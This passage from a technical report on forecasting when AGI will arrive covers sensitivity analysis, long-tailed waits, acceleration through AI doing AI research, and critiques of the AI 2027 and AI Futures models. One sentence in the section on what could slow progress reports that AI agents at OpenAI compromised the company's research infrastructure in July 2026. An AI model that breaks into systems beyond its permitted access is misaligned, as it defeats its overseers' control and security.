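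| Effective compute: a thousandfold to a hundred-millionfold to go, growth 11- to 22-fold a year | 2.7 | 1.3 | 94% |

The second row changes only the slowest growth rate, and position goes from being the less important input to being much more important than the growth rate. The third row combines METR's rough range for going from half of AI research tasks to 99% with the two growth rates for effective compute above. When progress is measured in effective compute, the growth rate is known fairly well but the distance is hardly known at all.

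Whether growth matters more than position depends on the range the modeller gives each. Changing the ranges doesn't alter how the wait responds to each input in the formula, but an input that the modeller already knows well can't add much uncertainty to the wait. The input with the larger ratio in the table usually contributes more of that uncertainty.

### When both inputs come from the same data

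The simulation drew position and growth independently. Real estimates are often linked, and then the variances no longer simply add:

Var(ln T) = Var(ln L) + Var(ln g) − 2 × Cov(ln L, ln g)

The last term, the covariance, is negative when a long distance tends to go with slow growth. The formula subtracts this term, so a negative covariance widens the forecast.

Estimating both inputs from the same two readings creates exactly this link. In the example used earlier for measuring growth, AI stood at 4% two years ago and stands at 9% now, which gives a wait of 5.9 years. Suppose the reading of 9% is wrong. If the true position is higher, AI has less far to go and has also been growing faster than the modeller thought. Both corrections bring the date forward:

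| True position now | L | g | Years left | Years left if g stayed at 0.405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.75% | 2.70 | 0.262 | 10.3 | 6.6 |
| 9% | 2.41 | 0.405 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 12% | 2.12 | 0.549 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

This error changes the arrival date by 6.4 years in all, but a modeller who treated the growth rate, g, as separate from the present level, L, would count only 1.4 of them. The modeller can avoid this mistake by drawing the two readings at random, each with its own measurement error, and calculating L and g from the same pair every time.

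A different link between present position and growth rate narrows the forecast. Scales on which AGI is very far away, such as effective compute, also tend to show very fast growth. A modeller who can't decide between two scales should therefore pick one at random for each draw and take both the present position and the growth rate from it.

The invented bounds show how much a link between distance and growth rate can matter. In the first row below, a longer distance always goes with slower growth, and in the last row it always goes with faster growth.

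| Link between inputs | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far goes with slow | 2.4 | 7.4 | 11.4 | 27.5 |
| None | 3.4 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Far goes with fast | 6.7 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 10.0 |

The median is the same in every row, but the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles varies from about three years to 25, so the median alone doesn't show that the assumption matters.

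Davidson built such links into his simulation for Open Philanthropy. For instance, he assumed that investment in AI can grow faster if AGI needs less training compute, because the investment starts from a lower base. This ties short distances to fast growth, which widens the spread of dates. Davidson later thought he had made these links too strong, which made extreme outcomes too likely.

His simulation also linked inputs by discarding impossible combinations. If a set of random inputs implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, or more than 5% of research and development, the program drew again. This check is sensible, since a forecast should at least agree with the present, but it can shift the inputs away from what the modeller chose. Davidson's median for the gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them fell from 4 orders of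 magnitude to 3.3 as a result.

### The long tail

The slowest growth rate in the invented bounds is 10% a year, so no wait can be longer than 48.3 years. Suppose the modeller lowers this minimum to zero and keeps g evenly spread between 0 and 0.693.

For a given log distance, the wait exceeds t years when g is below L / t. The chance of drawing such a g is L / (0.693 × t). Averaging over all values of L replaces L with its midpoint, 2.905, so

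chance of waiting more than t years = 2.905 / (0.693 × t) = 4.19 / t

This holds for any t above 6.6 years. The chance of waiting more than 50 years is 8%, and the chance of waiting more than 100 is 4%. The chance falls so slowly that the mean wait is infinite. Waits between 50 and 100 years add 2.9 years to the mean, waits between 100 and 200 years add another 2.9, and so does every further doubling.

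The computer will not report an infinite mean. It will report an ordinary-looking number that tends to rise by about ten years each time the modeller runs ten times as many draws. Lowering the slowest growth rate step by step shows the same problem:

| Slowest growth per year | Median | Mean | Chance of more than 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 | 9.6 | 0% |
| 1% | 8.3 | 18.0 | 7.0% |
| 0.1% | 8.4 | 27.5 | 8.2% |
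| 0% | 8.4 | infinite | 8.4% |

The median varies by one year across the table. The mean depends almost entirely on whether the slowest possible growth rate is 1%, 0.1% or zero, and modellers are unlikely to have evidence to distinguish between these. This is a strong reason to report medians and other percentiles.

An infinite mean also requires that growth rates very close to zero be about as likely as slightly higher ones. METR drew the inputs of its automation model from triangular distributions, which peak in the middle and fall to nothing at the bounds. If g has a symmetrical triangular spread between 0 and 0.693, the chance of waiting more than 50 years drops from 8.4% to 1.6%, and the mean is a finite 11.6 years. (The slow tail is not peculiar to steady growth, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove for one model of self-accelerating progress.)

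Published forecasts have the same lopsided shape. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at AI Futures, wrote in December 2025 that his 10th percentile for the full automation of coding was mid-2027, his median mid-2032 and his 90th percentile 2085, or about 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years away. He had adjusted his model's output by hand to allow for mistakes and missing factors. The adjustment made the median less than two years later, from late 2030, but the 90th percentile 23 years later, from 2062.

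#### No growth and decline

A separate probability that growth stops for good is simpler to handle than a spread of g that reaches zero, because the draws in which growth stops count as "never". With a 15% chance of "never", the median of the invented example moves from 7.4 years to 8.5, and with a 30% chance it moves to 10.9. At 50% or more there is no median date, because at least half of the draws have no date. Likewise, there is no 90th percentile once the chance of "never" exceeds 10%.

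If g is negative, the position shrinks every year and never reaches 1, but the formula still returns a number. With L at 2.9 and g at −0.05, it gives −58 years, as if AGI had arrived 58 years ago. If the program averages such values with the rest, the possibility of decline will make AGI look closer. The program has to check the sign of g before dividing, and record "never" when g is zero or less.

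Both cases assume that the stop or decline is permanent. A pause is often more plausible, and the modeller can add its length to the arrival time. A 20% chance of a ten-year pause raises the mean arrival time from 9.6 years to 11.6 and the median from 7.4 to 9.1, and every draw still gives an arrival date.

Some forecasters exclude runs that don't reach AGI before a cut-off. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy did this when it reported how quickly AI would go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks. It left out runs without full automation by 2100, which made up at least a tenth of the main simulation. This is reasonable if the report says so clearly, as Davidson's did, but the choice of cut-off affects the result. In the invented example with g spread from zero, the mean arrival time is 12.5 years if we count only arrivals within 75 years, and 16.3 years if we count those within 200.

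### One input at a time, or all together

The easiest way to find out which input matters most is to change one and hold the rest at their middle values. In the invented example, changing only the position varies the wait from 3.1 to 11.7 years, while changing only the growth rate varies it from 4.2 to 30.5 years. This correctly ranks the growth rate as more important, but neither test comes near the longest wait of 48.3 years, which requires both a distant position and slow growth.

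Varying all the inputs at once captures such combinations. For the invented bounds, position alone accounts for 22% of the variance of T in years, growth alone for 70%, and the two acting together for the remaining 8%. The earlier split had no joint part because it used logarithms. In a model with dozens of inputs that multiply or divide one another, the joint part can be much larger.

Davidson tested one input at a time. He moved each from its cautious value to its aggressive value and held the others fixed. He was interested in takeoff speed, the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Open Philanthropy lists the most important inputs in order, beginning with these:

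1. the training compute that AGI requires
2. the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them
3. the loss of efficiency when more researchers work at the same time
4. the return on software research, meaning how much a given effort improves algorithms.

The first two are distances, and the next two affect growth. This fits the table of variance shares above, in which distance has the largest share on the effective compute scale. The first input also affects growth. If AGI requires little compute, developers will still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so they can increase that share quickly.

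The list is also not a ranking for arrival dates. With the requirement for AGI fixed, a narrower gap makes takeoff faster but delays AGI, because AI that can help with research arrives later.

Davidson also varied all the inputs together in 10,000 runs. Takeoff lasted about five years with every input at his best guess, but the median across the runs was about three. One reason is that the program discarded impossible combinations of inputs, which shortened the typical gap. Another is that in some runs, but not the best-guess run, research was much easier to automate than other work. So a modeller with a more complicated model can't count on the midpoints giving the median, as they did in the two-input example.

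In *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI, which wrote the code for Davidson's model, calls the one-at-a-time test a "superficial sensitivity analysis" but the simulation of all inputs "specially important".

For each of the eight inputs in its model of AI research automation, METR fixed that input at a series of values, drew the others at random, and recorded the median year in which AI could do 99% of the tasks. The inputs that mattered most were how quickly software research runs into diminishing returns and how much additional effective compute it takes to automate a given share of tasks. The other six had modest effects. For example, the split between labour and computing power mattered little because both were growing fast.

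Neither of the two main inputs could easily delay the median past 2036 by itself. With strongly diminishing returns, the median was 2034. With slow automation, it passed 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% of tasks automated took more than 37 times as much effective compute, which is near the top of METR's range. METR concluded that later dates would need both strongly diminishing returns and slow automation. A chart that varies one input at a time doesn't show this combined effect, so it helps to run the unfavourable values together as well.

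Changing one input while holding the others fixed can also produce a combination that makes no sense. In the AI Futures model, the time horizon of AI systems grows faster than exponentially by default. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its forecasters, switched to plain exponential growth and kept his other settings. This delayed his forecast for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. With the recent doubling time of about four months, the forecast became 2030. But Kokotajlo doubted that he should have kept the other settings, because someone who believes in plain exponential growth probably also interprets time horizons differently and would require a different horizon for full automation.

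In their review, Sarma and colleagues call the sensitivity of compute-based models to their inputs "extreme". Their main example is Biological Anchors, a 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra that uses the workings of the human brain to estimate how much compute AGI needs. They write that modest changes to its biological estimates can shift the predicted arrival date by decades.

Open Philanthropy gives the model's dates for three requirements: 2043 for 10^33 operations, 2050 for 10^36 and 2062 for 10^39. Raising the requirement a millionfold therefore delays the date by 19 years. The first thousandfold increase adds 7 years and the second adds 12, because growth slows down. Once spending on the largest training run reaches about $200 billion, it grows by only 3% a year in the model, while hardware and software each double every 2.5 years. That makes g about 0.58, so each further tenfold increase in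 the requirement adds 3.9 years.

The model's dates vary by decades because estimates of the brain's computing power vary by many orders of magnitude, not because the model is especially sensitive to small changes. To narrow the range of dates, forecasters therefore need better evidence about how much compute AGI requires rather than a better formula.

Sarma and colleagues also write that the inputs Davidson added, especially the rate and ceiling of research automation, "dominate the output" of his model. Davidson's own ranking of the inputs only partly supports this. The claim fits the input ranked second, the gap in effective compute, which governs how quickly tasks become automated. But the input ranked first, the compute that AGI requires, was already in Biological Anchors.

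All these tests vary a model's inputs but keep its equations fixed. When AI Futures replaced its earlier model in December 2025, its forecast date for a superhuman AI coder became about five years later. New parameter estimates accounted for roughly one of those years, and slower projected growth in computing power and staff for another. The other three came from changes to how the model represents research, including diminishing returns that the old version had left out. Varying the old model's inputs would not have revealed that omission.

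## When the growth rate itself changes

The formula T = L / g assumes that AI grows by the same percentage every year until it reaches full AGI. The rate could rise, because AI systems already help build their successors. It could also fall, because developers may run short of money, chips or good ideas. A third input, the acceleration parameter e, lets the model represent either change.

### Adding the acceleration parameter

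Suppose the growth rate depends on how far AI has advanced since today:

growth rate = g · (position / today's position)^e

Here g is today's growth rate, and e = 0 means the rate stays constant. If e is 0.3, the rate rises by 23% every time the position doubles, so each doubling takes 19% less time than the last. If e is −0.3, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last.

To find the arrival time, let x be the natural logarithm of the growth since today. It starts at 0 and reaches L, the log distance, when AI reaches full AGI. Because the position has by then grown by a factor of exp(x), x rises at a rate of g · exp(e·x) a year. A small step dx therefore takes

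dt = exp(−e·x) / g · dx

Adding up these steps from 0 to L gives

T = (1 − exp(−e·L)) / (e·g)

This formula gives 0/0 when e is exactly zero. But when e is very small, the numerator is almost e·L, so the result is almost L / g.

The table shows the wait in years if AI is now growing by 100% a year (g = 0.693):

| Today's position | e = 0.3 | e = 0 | e = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
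| 1% | 3.6 | 6.6 | 14.3 |
| 0.1% | 4.2 | 10.0 | 33.4 |

A modeller who puts AI at 1% when it is really at 0.1% will forecast AGI 3.3 years too early if growth is steady, 0.6 years too early if it accelerates, and 19 years too early if it slows. Starting lower means AI has further to go, and it covers the extra distance last, when accelerating growth is at its fastest and slowing growth is at its slowest.

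Acceleration puts an upper limit on the wait. Because exp(−e·L) is always positive, T must be less than 1 / (e·g), which is 4.8 years when e is 0.3 and g is 0.693. This limit holds even if AI is only a billionth of the way to AGI. Halving today's growth rate, g, still doubles the wait, whatever the value of e.

At the other extreme, when e = −1, the growth rate halves each time the position doubles, so AI gains the same amount every year. Hanson used this straight line to turn his survey answers into dates. Starting from 1%, AI takes 143 years to reach AGI.

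For the invented bounds (position 1% to 30%, growth 10% to 100% a year), letting e range from −0.3 to 0.3 moves the earliest arrival only from 1.7 years to 1.5, but moves the latest from 48 years to 104.

The growth rate in this formula is today's rate, not the average of the past few years. If the position has just risen tenfold, today's rate is 44% higher than the average over that rise when e is 0.3, and 28% lower when e is −0.3. Assuming acceleration but using an old average therefore makes the forecast too late.

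The formula also predicts that AI will eventually reach an infinite level, which is impossible. With e at 0.3 and a start of 1%, AI reaches AGI after 3.6 years and the infinite level 1.2 years later. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed without this happening. Genewein and colleagues expect physical limits and other frictions to bend such a curve into an S-shape well before it reaches infinity. An AGI forecast can still hold if the curve bends after the position reaches 1, but nobody knows where it will bend.

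### AI research as a feedback loop

The main argument for acceleration is that AI can do AI research. Better AI adds to the research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Li and colleagues use an equation for this loop from a 2026 working paper by Chan and others:

growth rate of software quality = constant · E^λ / A^β

A is the quality of AI software and E is the research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves. If AI does all the research, effort grows in proportion to software quality, so E can be replaced by A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), which means that

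e = λ − β

Chan and others' central estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so e is 0.39. But one estimate of the ratio λ/β has a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09. If β stays at 1.01, that interval puts e between −0.28 and 1.10. For AI at 1% that now doubles every year, the wait is 13.4 years at the low end of that range and 1.3 years at the high end. Under full automation of research, progress therefore accelerates only if the extra effort outweighs the growing difficulty.

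People still do much of the work today, which weakens the loop. In METR's automation model, AI does its share of research tasks almost instantly and people spend all their time on the rest. If AI can do a fraction f of the tasks, human researchers get through the work 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. Automating half the tasks doubles their speed, automating 90% multiplies it by 10, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the speed, just as going from zero to 50% does. A single fixed value of e can't represent this pattern, in which automation adds little at first and a great deal near the end.

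#### Evidence from 2026

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much research its agents do. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked less in total than the humans. By October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), each researcher was running 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May.

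Agents now complete nearly half of two- to four-hour research tasks, but success varies widely with the kind of work. OpenAI put success at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In the six months before the September report, people also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

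Agents have contributed least to deciding what to research. High-level planning made up a minimal share of their output in August. Infobae reports that researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some people who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

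None of these figures directly measures how much faster research is going, but a survey question comes closer. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If six people with agents are worth ten without, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The answer is hypothetical, and the gain in overall progress is probably smaller, because research also needs computing power. OpenAI expects progress to speed up by less than its measures of agent use, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and computing power may become a tighter limit.

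A modeller can also estimate e directly by comparing growth at two positions:

e = ln(later growth rate / earlier growth rate) / ln(later position / earlier position)

METR's time horizons, as Lee listed them, doubled every 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1 and every 3.0 months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The growth rate was therefore 2.1 times higher in the second period, and the midpoint horizon, on a log scale, was about 29 times longer. This makes e equal to ln 2.1 / ln 29, or 0.22. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and using those two endpoints gives e values of −0.09 and 0.38. The data suggest acceleration but can't rule out a slight slowdown.

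Even a reliable value of 0.22 would not show that AI's help with research caused the acceleration. Kokotajlo, writing for AI Futures in December 2025, thought it more likely that growth sped up because companies began using much more reinforcement learning in 2024. If so, growth would slow again once it took up most of the computation used in training, because companies could no longer increase reinforcement learning so quickly.

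### What could slow progress

AI Futures lists chip production, investment, recruitment and energy as limits that developers might reach in the near future. Investment is the clearest case. Ten more years of the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate would multiply spending on AI hardware by about 9,500. Starting from $100 billion a year, spending would reach almost $1,000 trillion, several times the output of the world economy. Growth in spending therefore has to slow, though not necessarily before AGI.

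The slowdown could be moderate. If spending stopped growing but chips still improved 1.5-fold a year and algorithms threefold, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year rather than 11-fold. The continuous growth rate would fall from 2.42 to 1.50, so covering any given distance would take 61% longer, or more if algorithms also improved more slowly.

Forecasters usually model such limits as a schedule. METR assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and that yearly growth then declines from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. It also assumes that the number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. With a schedule, the slowdown depends on the date, whereas with e it depends on AI's position. A schedule suits limits such as power stations and chip factories, which take years to build however good AI has become.

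The growing difficulty of research fits e better. Suppose β is 1, the top of METR's range. If research output doubles and stays at its new level, software improves twice as fast at first. But by the time software is twice as good, the next improvement is twice as hard to find, and the growth rate is back where it started. Growth stays exponential only if research effort keeps growing. With Chan and others' values, effort has to rise by 65% each time software quality doubles.

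If the effort stayed constant, e would be −β, or about −1, and growth would be linear instead of exponential. Companies have sustained AI's percentage growth partly by hiring more people and buying more chips. When those inputs grow more slowly, AI's own contribution has to make up the difference to keep the growth rate from falling.

Safety measures can slow development too. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August, new security rules cut the computing power going to experiments with Astra-class models by 59% within a week. Total computing power for experiments hardly changed, because researchers used other models more, which offset about 85% of the cut. Restricting one kind of model may therefore reduce growth much less than the cut in that model's computing power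 suggests.

So far the limits have not visibly slowed the best AI. Kokotajlo thought in December 2025 that a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, but time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in METR's November 2026 update.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. A separate model supported its dates by forecasting when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

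The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolated METR's time horizons. It began with a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, while another forecaster chose 1.5 months. The forecasters put a 40 to 45% chance on steady exponential growth and a similar chance on each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. They then shortened the predicted time further to account for AI's help with research.

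In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal calculated that the doublings in the accelerating version can never take more than 45 months in total. The first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (4.05 months, then 3.65, and so on), so their sum cannot exceed 4.5 / 0.1. In the notation used here, e is 0.15, and the 45 months are the longest possible wait, 1 / (e·g).

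The table applies that arithmetic, before the allowance for AI's help with research, to both endpoints and to a starting horizon 60 billion times shorter (with 167 working hours to a month):

| Starting horizon | Horizon required | Doublings | Wait with steady growth | Wait if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
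| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, an AI with almost no ability, limited to tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds, becomes a superhuman coder in under four years. According to titotal, a Reddit user ran the full simulation from that starting point and found that the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The median moved much further because it also reflects the runs without built-in acceleration.

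The model included no uncertainty about the 10%. Titotal also found the reasons given for it weak. One was that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Titotal doubted this, especially for language models, which have far more worked examples of short tasks to learn from. Another reason was that horizons had recently doubled faster. But many accelerating curves would fit a recent speed-up, and some critics objected that the model counted the same evidence twice, since AI's help with research could also explain the speed-up.

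Lifland at first replied that the starting point did matter, because medians ranging from 2027 to 2035 differed greatly. He later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the horizon started very low, and said he would have given rapid acceleration a much lower chance if current AI had been that weak. The acceleration setting was therefore a judgement about AI with a 15-minute horizon, and it no longer made sense if someone changed the horizon without changing the setting.

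Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, and they paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. But they defended the assumption of acceleration, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is surely easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They also thought it better to estimate an important effect by judgement than to leave it out for lack of data. An updated version of the model had medians of 2029 and 2030, and still gave a roughly 25 to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

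They have a good case that e might be above zero on this scale, since an AI that can do tasks of any length must at some point improve faster than a steady exponential. That supports acceleration at some point, but not a 10% reduction that starts immediately. The critics were right that once a modeller fixes e at 0.15 and g at a doubling every 4.5 months, superhuman coders will arrive within 45 months wherever AI stands today. A reader who sees a measured time horizon among the inputs could easily think the measurement determined the date.

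### The AI Futures Model

The same group released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. It has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone, when it could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. In the second, AI gets better at choosing good experiments and learning from them, which the group calls research taste, until it can do all of a company's AI research. In the third, AI improves itself without needing human researchers.

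The same feedback loop operates in all three stages. Human labour, AI labour and computing power for experiments produce research. Research makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute. More effective compute makes AI better at coding and choosing experiments, which adds to research. The model therefore calculates how the growth rate changes from year to year instead of assuming a fixed e. The main inputs are the growth of computing power and staff, the effective compute an Automated Coder requires, the speed at which research taste improves, and the rate at which ideas become harder to find.

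In the original version, the effective compute requirement came from extending METR's time horizons, usually on a faster-than-exponential curve. So the new model kept the assumption that critics had attacked. That assumption is one of 33 parameters, and changing it alone can move the coding date by two decades.

With every parameter at its median, the old model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons accelerated, or September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model forecast one in December 2031, between three and five years later, depending on the old forecast used. Changes to how the model represents research account for three of the five years in the longer delay. Two of those three years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it has fully automated coding.

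In the old model, the forecasters had assumed without noticing that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast forever. This left out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They had also overestimated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder, about half of which was due to a programming error. The third year came from including computing power for experiments, which the old model had left out.

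The new model also gives a lower probability that progress accelerates once AI does all the research. In the old model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, with better research taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Measured by research speed, e fell from about 0.5 to about −0.26. The forecasters remain very unsure of the sign, since doublings get faster in 38% of their simulations. Growth in computing power can still keep progress going when e is negative.

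METR's simpler model shows that a date in the early 2030s doesn't require e to be positive. The model has no built-in acceleration of time horizons and no separate improvement in research taste. In its simulations, software efficiency grows very fast but more slowly than an exponential, and the median date for 99% automation of AI research is still mid-2032. Many of the inputs were educated guesses, so METR went too far in concluding that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hit a wall or people deliberately slowed it.

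#### The 2026 updates

The forecasts soon moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

AI Futures' later *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) says that people disagree strongly about how much time horizons will accelerate, which leads to vastly different forecasts. The group therefore added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up an AI company's programmers.

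The simple version of the uplift method is the two-input model from the beginning of this report. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the forecasters subtract 1 to get a scale with a true zero. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. The present position is then 1/19, or 5.3%, and the remaining 4.2 doublings take 21 months.

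Estimates of the present position vary widely. A METR study measured uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 but probably underestimated it, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at about 4 in April 2026, and they may have overestimated it. If uplift doubles every five months, the wait is 33 months from an uplift of 1.2 and 13 months from an uplift of 4. A fifteenfold difference in position (uplift minus 1) therefore moves the date by less than two years, because growth is so fast. The employee surveys imply an even shorter doubling time of about 3.5 months.

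The forecasters expect uplift to accelerate somewhat too, but they think this matters much less than it does for time horizons. That is the method's main advantage, because they can debate the size of a speed-up that programmers already experience rather than when a curve becomes infinite. The model now also allows for the time needed to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software, which makes extremely fast progress less likely. Their dates now assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out any slowdown imposed by governments.

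### Random breakthroughs and the infinite wait

Real improvements come one at a time and at unpredictable moments, but all these models treat research as a smooth flow. In their October 2026 paper, Li and colleagues kept the feedback equation with e at 0.39 and made the timing of improvements random. Improvements arrive independently of one another, and each multiplies AI's capability by some factor greater than 1. The average wait for the next improvement shrinks as capability rises. They calculated when capability becomes infinite, which they call the explosion.

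Randomness doesn't affect whether an explosion happens. If e is positive, it is certain, and if e is zero or negative, it never comes. But randomness does spread out the date, and it does so far more when progress consists of a few large steps. These are the paper's results for AI that starts by doubling about every 4.5 months:

| Size of each improvement | Average months to explosion | 5th to 95th percentile |
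|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 |

Large steps also make acceleration harder to detect. Li and colleagues asked when an observer could tell acceleration from steady growth with a 5% chance of error, assuming the observer sees every improvement and knows exactly how fast progress would be in each case. If each improvement adds 1% to capability, the observer needs 130 improvements, which take about seven months and leave ten months before the explosion on average. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs nine, which take 17 months and leave less than two. Real forecasters know much less than this observer, so they should expect to learn the value of e later.

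These calculations take e as known. Li and colleagues get their most surprising result by treating it as uncertain. Ignoring randomness, the wait for the explosion is 1 / (e·g), so it is longer than t years whenever e is below 1 / (g·t). If values of e just above zero are about as likely as slightly larger ones, the chance of waiting longer than t years is roughly proportional to 1 / t. As when a steady growth rate might be close to zero, this chance declines so slowly that the average wait is infinite, even if the modeller is certain that e is positive and that an explosion will therefore happen.

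The typical wait can still be short. Li and colleagues used a spread of values that matches the 90% interval for λ/β. That spread gives a 74% chance that an explosion ever happens. If it does happen, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten.

The average wait is infinite for the explosion but not for AGI. AGI is at a finite distance, so the wait for it approaches L / g as e falls towards zero. If AI is at 1% and doubles every 4.5 months, AGI takes at most 30 months to arrive for any positive e, even if the explosion takes a century. AGI also arrives in the 26% of cases with no explosion, but later. The average wait for AGI could be infinite only for some other reason, such as a growth rate g that might be close to zero today.

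The explosion depends on fragile assumptions. Li and colleagues prove that capability never becomes infinite if each improvement takes a fixed time, whether a week or a year, to reach the AI systems that do research. Growth is still much faster than exponential. With a delay of three months, the logarithm of capability doubles about every six months. Moving a share of the automated workforce to other work, such as safety research, can also prevent an explosion, but only if that share keeps growing. A constant share only delays the explosion. To prevent it, the share has to reach 47% by the time AI is ten times as capable as today, and 85% by the time it is a thousand times as capable.

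Li and colleagues stress that the paper's dates are illustrations, because nobody can count "improvements" or measure their size. A forecaster estimating when AGI will arrive can avoid the question of infinity by stopping the calculation at position 1. The choice of e still matters, and the evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether e is above or below zero.

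## Checking the model and revising it

Each year that passes without AGI should move the forecast later, though by less than one might expect. In the simulation with the invented bounds (position 1% to 30%, growth 10% to 100% a year), AGI arrives within three years in only 6% of the draws. If three years pass without it, the modeller deletes those draws, and the median date moves from 7.4 years after the start to 7.7, a delay of about four months.

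| Years without AGI | Draws ruled out | Median, in years from the start | Median wait still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 6% | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 25% | 9.1 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 67% | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 91% | 25.6 | 5.6 |

After five or six years without AGI, the remaining wait stops shrinking and starts to grow, because most of the surviving draws have slow growth. A modeller who gave "never" a 15% chance should also raise it, but only to 16% after three years and to 35% after ten.

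### What a new measurement does

Three years of waiting also bring new data, which can change the forecast far more than the wait itself. Suppose a study finds that AI's position is growing by between 20% and 30% a year. The continuous rate g then lies between 0.182 and 0.262, with a midpoint of 0.222. The middle log distance is still 2.905, so the median wait is 2.905 / 0.222, or 13.1 years. The study moves the date by 5.7 years, about fifteen times as far as three years without AGI moved it. Even if the modeller sees a one in five chance that the study is worthless and keeps the old range for that case, the median wait is 12.1 years.

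Something similar happened in November 2026, in the other direction, with the estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. It came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives its 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Lifland then moved his median for a "superhuman AI researcher" from about 2030 to 2027. (A company with this AI would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.)

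We can use the formula to roughly check a revision of that size. The middle of 2030 was 3.65 years away. If growth is 1.9 times as fast, the wait shortens to 1.9 years and ends in autumn 2028, with an interval from early 2028 to spring 2029. To reach 2027, Lifland also had to expect further acceleration or place AI nearer the endpoint than before.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs that matched the new evidence. They took METR's report to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Runs with that speed-up in November 2026 had a median date of February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates became later because the remaining runs were accelerating less steeply.

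This kind of filtering is easy to do and works with any simulation. But even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given such a large speed-up less than a 4% chance. When something that unlikely happens, there is reason to doubt the equations as well as the inputs, and the few runs that match it tend to be unusual in other ways. In most of the matching runs here, AI already had the research judgement of a median human researcher. The group looked for the fault in its model but reached no firm conclusion.

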